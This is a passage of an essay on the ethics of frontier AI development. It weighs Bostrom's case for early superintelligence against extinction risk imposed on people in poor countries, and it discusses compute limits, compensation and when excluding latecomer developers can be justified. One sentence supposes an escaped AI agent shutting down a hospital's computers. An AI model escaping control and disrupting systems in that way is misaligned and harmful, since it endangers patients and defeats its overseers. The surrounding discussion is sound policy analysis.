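The gain would be far larger if advanced AI cured most diseases and stopped ageing. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers this possibility from the standpoint of people alive today, leaving future generations aside. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

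(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the same formula would put the limit at 33%.

About 170,000 people die every day, so adding 0.1 percentage points of extinction risk causes as many expected deaths as 48 days of deaths from all causes. A latecomer could argue that a new developer would be worth this risk if it brought the end of ageing forward by two months.

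But Bostrom's argument concerns when superintelligence arrives, and a patient in Malawi would gain as much from an American cure as from a Korean one. A latecomer would speed up its arrival mainly by overtaking the leaders or making them hurry, and most race models suggest that hurrying could add far more than 0.1 points of risk. In many of the cases he considers, Bostrom favours reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, but a close rival makes pausing harder. He also finds that longer waits become worthwhile if people value each extra year less as their lives get longer.

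Bostrom stresses that his models are not policy recommendations. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position Haggstrom finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. The comparison leaves out consent, since a farmer in Malawi cannot refuse the risk from a laboratory in California or Seoul the way a patient can refuse an operation.

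### Who bears the risk and who gains

Adding up expected deaths ignores how they are distributed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives the example of choosing between exposing one person to a 90% chance of death and exposing a hundred people to a 1% chance each. Someone who only minimises expected deaths must choose the first, because 0.9 is less than 1. They must also prefer a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die to a 1 in 1,000 chance that one does, even if they especially want to avoid large disasters. For AI, these two objections conflict, because concern for individuals at high risk favours the sick child, while a special fear of large disasters favours keeping developers few.

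*Equality or Priority?* (Parfit 1991) distinguishes a belief in equality from the priority view, which holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Suppose we count each life among the poorest fifth of humanity three times, and all the children saved belong to that fifth. The weighting also increases the loss from extinction, because the poor would die too. In the first row of the table, the break-even time falls from 17 years to about 8.

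Bostrom thinks that priority for the worst off is a reason to build superintelligence sooner, since people who are poor or sick have less to lose and fewer years left to live. He finds that the younger populations of poor countries don't reverse this, because people in rich countries still have more years left on average. None of this raises f, because priority for the worst off gives the strongest claims to countries like Malawi, which mostly need access, and adds little to the claims of France or South Korea, which might build frontier systems.

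Contractualists ask whether a practice can be justified to each person it affects, and they compare individual claims one by one instead of adding them up. Ex ante contractualists judge each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed. A programme might, for example, cut a newborn's chance of dying before age five from 7% to 6.3% but add 0.1 percentage points to everyone's risk of extinction. The newborn gains 0.6 points overall and nobody else loses more than 0.1, so on this view she has the strongest claim.

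That reasoning can lead to extreme results. If the programme reached a million newborns, it would save 7,000 of them but cause 8.2 million expected deaths. Contractualists can avoid this by considering how many people are on each side when the competing claims are similar in strength, as Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF* allows. They must then decide whether a loss of 0.1 points is similar enough to a gain of 0.6 points.

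Rethink Priorities uses the ex ante view to argue that donors should generally protect poor people from malaria before trying to slightly reduce the risk of extinction. It concedes that the ranking would reverse if the risk from AI, and a donor's ability to reduce it, were large enough. Creating a risk, as a new frontier developer does, is also usually harder to justify than leaving an existing one in place, as a donor who buys bed nets does.

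Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, considers risks where one group gets all the benefit and another gets only the danger. In one case, an Amish farmer who never flies loses an arm to debris from a passing aircraft. Each of ten million people in his position has a one-in-a-million chance of such an injury, so about ten will suffer one. Endörfer argues that the ex ante view can justify compensating the farmer only for the tiny risk he faced. Ex post contractualists, who consider the harm that somebody will almost certainly suffer, can require compensation for the whole injury.

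The farmer's situation is like Malawi's, but the remedy is different. After an extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation, so it has to come beforehand. Unlike falling debris, extinction probably won't happen, but it would harm everyone if it did. Endörfer allows that even ex post contractualists may discount a harm that is unlikely to happen to anyone. Smaller AI accidents, such as an escaped agent shutting down a hospital's computers, are more like the debris, and their victims could receive full compensation.

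The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from the idea that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others. The right cannot be absolute, because then nobody could drive through a town where other people live. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hansson holds that we may expose a person to a risk if doing so is part of a fair system of sharing risks that also benefits her, as when drivers endanger each other but all get to drive.

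Incumbents do not clearly meet this condition. If three American companies each carry an independent 1% risk of catastrophe, a person in Malawi already faces a risk of just under 3% and gets little money and no vote in return. A fourth developer in Seoul would add another 0.97 points. If that added risk is too much to impose on Malawians, so is the existing 3%, unless they get much more from the American companies than they would from the Korean one. American officials therefore cannot cite Malawians' safety to keep a Korean company out while ignoring it for their own companies.

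Americans would have an even weaker complaint on their own behalf, because their companies impose the same kind of risk on Koreans. But that doesn't justify the risk to people in countries with no frontier developers, who bear it without imposing any in return. Letting every country impose such a risk would be worse for everyone. If 190 countries each had a developer with an independent 1% risk of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. A fair system for risks like these probably has to require equal restraint from all countries rather than give them an equal right to endanger each other.

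### Equality by restraint

Governments could also narrow the gap by limiting the leaders' training runs. Suppose a dangerous system takes 10²⁶ operations to train, the leaders' largest runs use 5 × 10²⁶, and a latecomer's use 10²⁵, a fiftyfold gap. Limiting everyone to 5 × 10²⁵ would immediately cut the gap to fivefold. The latecomer could later close it completely, and the limit would still prohibit anyone from training the dangerous system.

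A limit of 2 × 10²⁶ would also narrow the gap, but it would let every latecomer that could afford the compute build the dangerous system. Equal limits reconcile equity with safety only if they stay below the amount of compute needed to build that system, which keeps falling as algorithms improve.

The levelling-down objection is a standard philosophical objection to creating equality in this way. If some towns have no hospital, closing all the others would make the towns equal but help nobody. According to the objection, a theory that values equality for its own sake implies that the closures would be an improvement in at least one way, which seems absurd. Some egalitarians reply that they also value other things and would never support the closures overall. Parfit (2012) thinks this reply misses the point, because a theory should not make implausible claims about what counts as an improvement.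 Larry Temkin, an egalitarian, argues in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that the objection can be resisted.

The objection doesn't apply to a limit on AI training if the limit makes people safer, because even people who don't care about equality then have a reason to support it. The reduction in risk only has to outweigh the harm from delay. Suppose superintelligence would end all deaths from ageing, disease and accidents on the day it arrived. A year's delay would then lead to 62 million deaths, as many as would be expected from adding 0.76 percentage points to the risk of extinction. The limit would have to reduce the risk by more than that for each year of delay, or by less if AI's benefits came more slowly. In Gan's model, a common rule that delayed arrival by at most a year reduced the risk by 28 percentage points, though from a very high starting level.

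Relative position is a further reason for restraint. *More on Positional Goods* (Brighouse and Swift, 2004) defines positional goods as those whose absolute value to their owners depends on the owners' place in the distribution. A country's cyber defences, for instance, are worth less when its rivals' attacks improve. Freiman's *Priority and Position* explains that taking such a good from the better off can help the worse off, so people who give priority to the worse off may support levelling down too. But Freiman doubts that education and wealth are as positional as people suppose. The same doubt applies to AI, because although military and cyber advantages are largely positional, a cure for malaria works just as well if every other country has it.

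O'Neill, in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?*, argues that the proper scope of equality depends on the different ways inequality can be bad. If unequal AI is bad because it lets some countries bully others, limiting the leading countries helps those they would have bullied. But limiting them does not supply medicine, so it does not help if the problem is that poor countries lack it.

Restraint would not be better for everyone. Suppose a year's delay cuts the risk of extinction from 5% to 3%, and superintelligence would cure all diseases immediately. Anyone with more than about a 2% chance of dying during that year would be more likely to survive without the delay. That would include many people over 70 and many seriously ill people of any age. They could fairly object to losing a cure, which is a different complaint from levelling down.

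The objection also applies in full if the limit fails to reduce risk, because it would then make the leaders worse off without helping the latecomers. Bostrom warns that a pause could drive development underground, shift it to less scrupulous developers or produce rules that add costs without improving safety.

### When exclusion is defensible

Some governments may still want to keep latecomers below the frontier. To justify this to the people they exclude, they would probably have to show that it is necessary, put the same limits on incumbents, compensate those excluded, give them a voice and review the policy periodically. Each of these conditions has critics.

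Exclusion is necessary only if it lowers the risk more than milder measures, such as security inspections or a common limit. The case is strongest against a desperate developer close to the frontier, and there is almost no case for restricting ordinary compute in Malawi. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that exclusion can pass this test, because they expect it to delay the spread of capability by only a few months. Supporters of exclusion can object that proof of necessity might come too late. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it is better to delay a flight over a suspected engine fault that turns out to be harmless than to take off with a real one. That justifies acting on credible suspicion, but the argument would not be very convincing from a developer or country that applied it only to its competitors.

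Equal limits would make the incumbents' warnings more credible, because the incumbents would have to give up something too. Forethought's project would not impose equal limits, because its founders would keep training frontier models, and faster, while everyone else stopped. Dziuda's advice to limit the number of competitors and support those that remain would not impose them either. Scher and colleagues' halt comes closer, because the United States and China would also stop.

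Ex ante contractualists may think that incumbents owe only a small amount of compensation for a small risk, while latecomers may object that no payment can replace self-determination. Nobody could collect compensation after an extinction, so at least part of it has to be paid while the risk is ongoing.

Giving every country a voice cannot mean giving each one a veto. If everyone exposed to a risk had to consent, one objector could stop all the traffic in a town, and one government could stop all AI development. Belfield and Forethought both expect a small group to keep control because the United States would accept little else. But excluded countries could reasonably deny that a vote gives them a voice if it can never change the result. They also need a say over the evidence. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* observes that, for people who are not experts, the possibility that the experts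 are wrong may be a dominant part of the risk. If American scientists told the Indonesian government that an Indonesian developer would add 0.1 points to the risk, it would have good reason to want its own scientists to check the figure.

Periodic review matters because the danger may shrink as safety methods improve, and Bostrom warns that a temporary pause could become a permanent ban. Miotti's draft treaty provides for a review conference at least once a year. Scher and colleagues think the halt they propose may have to last for decades. Frequent reviews could undermine it, because a country that expects to be readmitted soon has a reason to keep its engineers and chips ready. Much also depends on whether the exclusion lapses when a review ends without agreement. If it doesn't, the latecomers have to persuade the incumbents to give up an advantage, rather than the incumbents having to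 persuade the latecomers to renew the exclusion.
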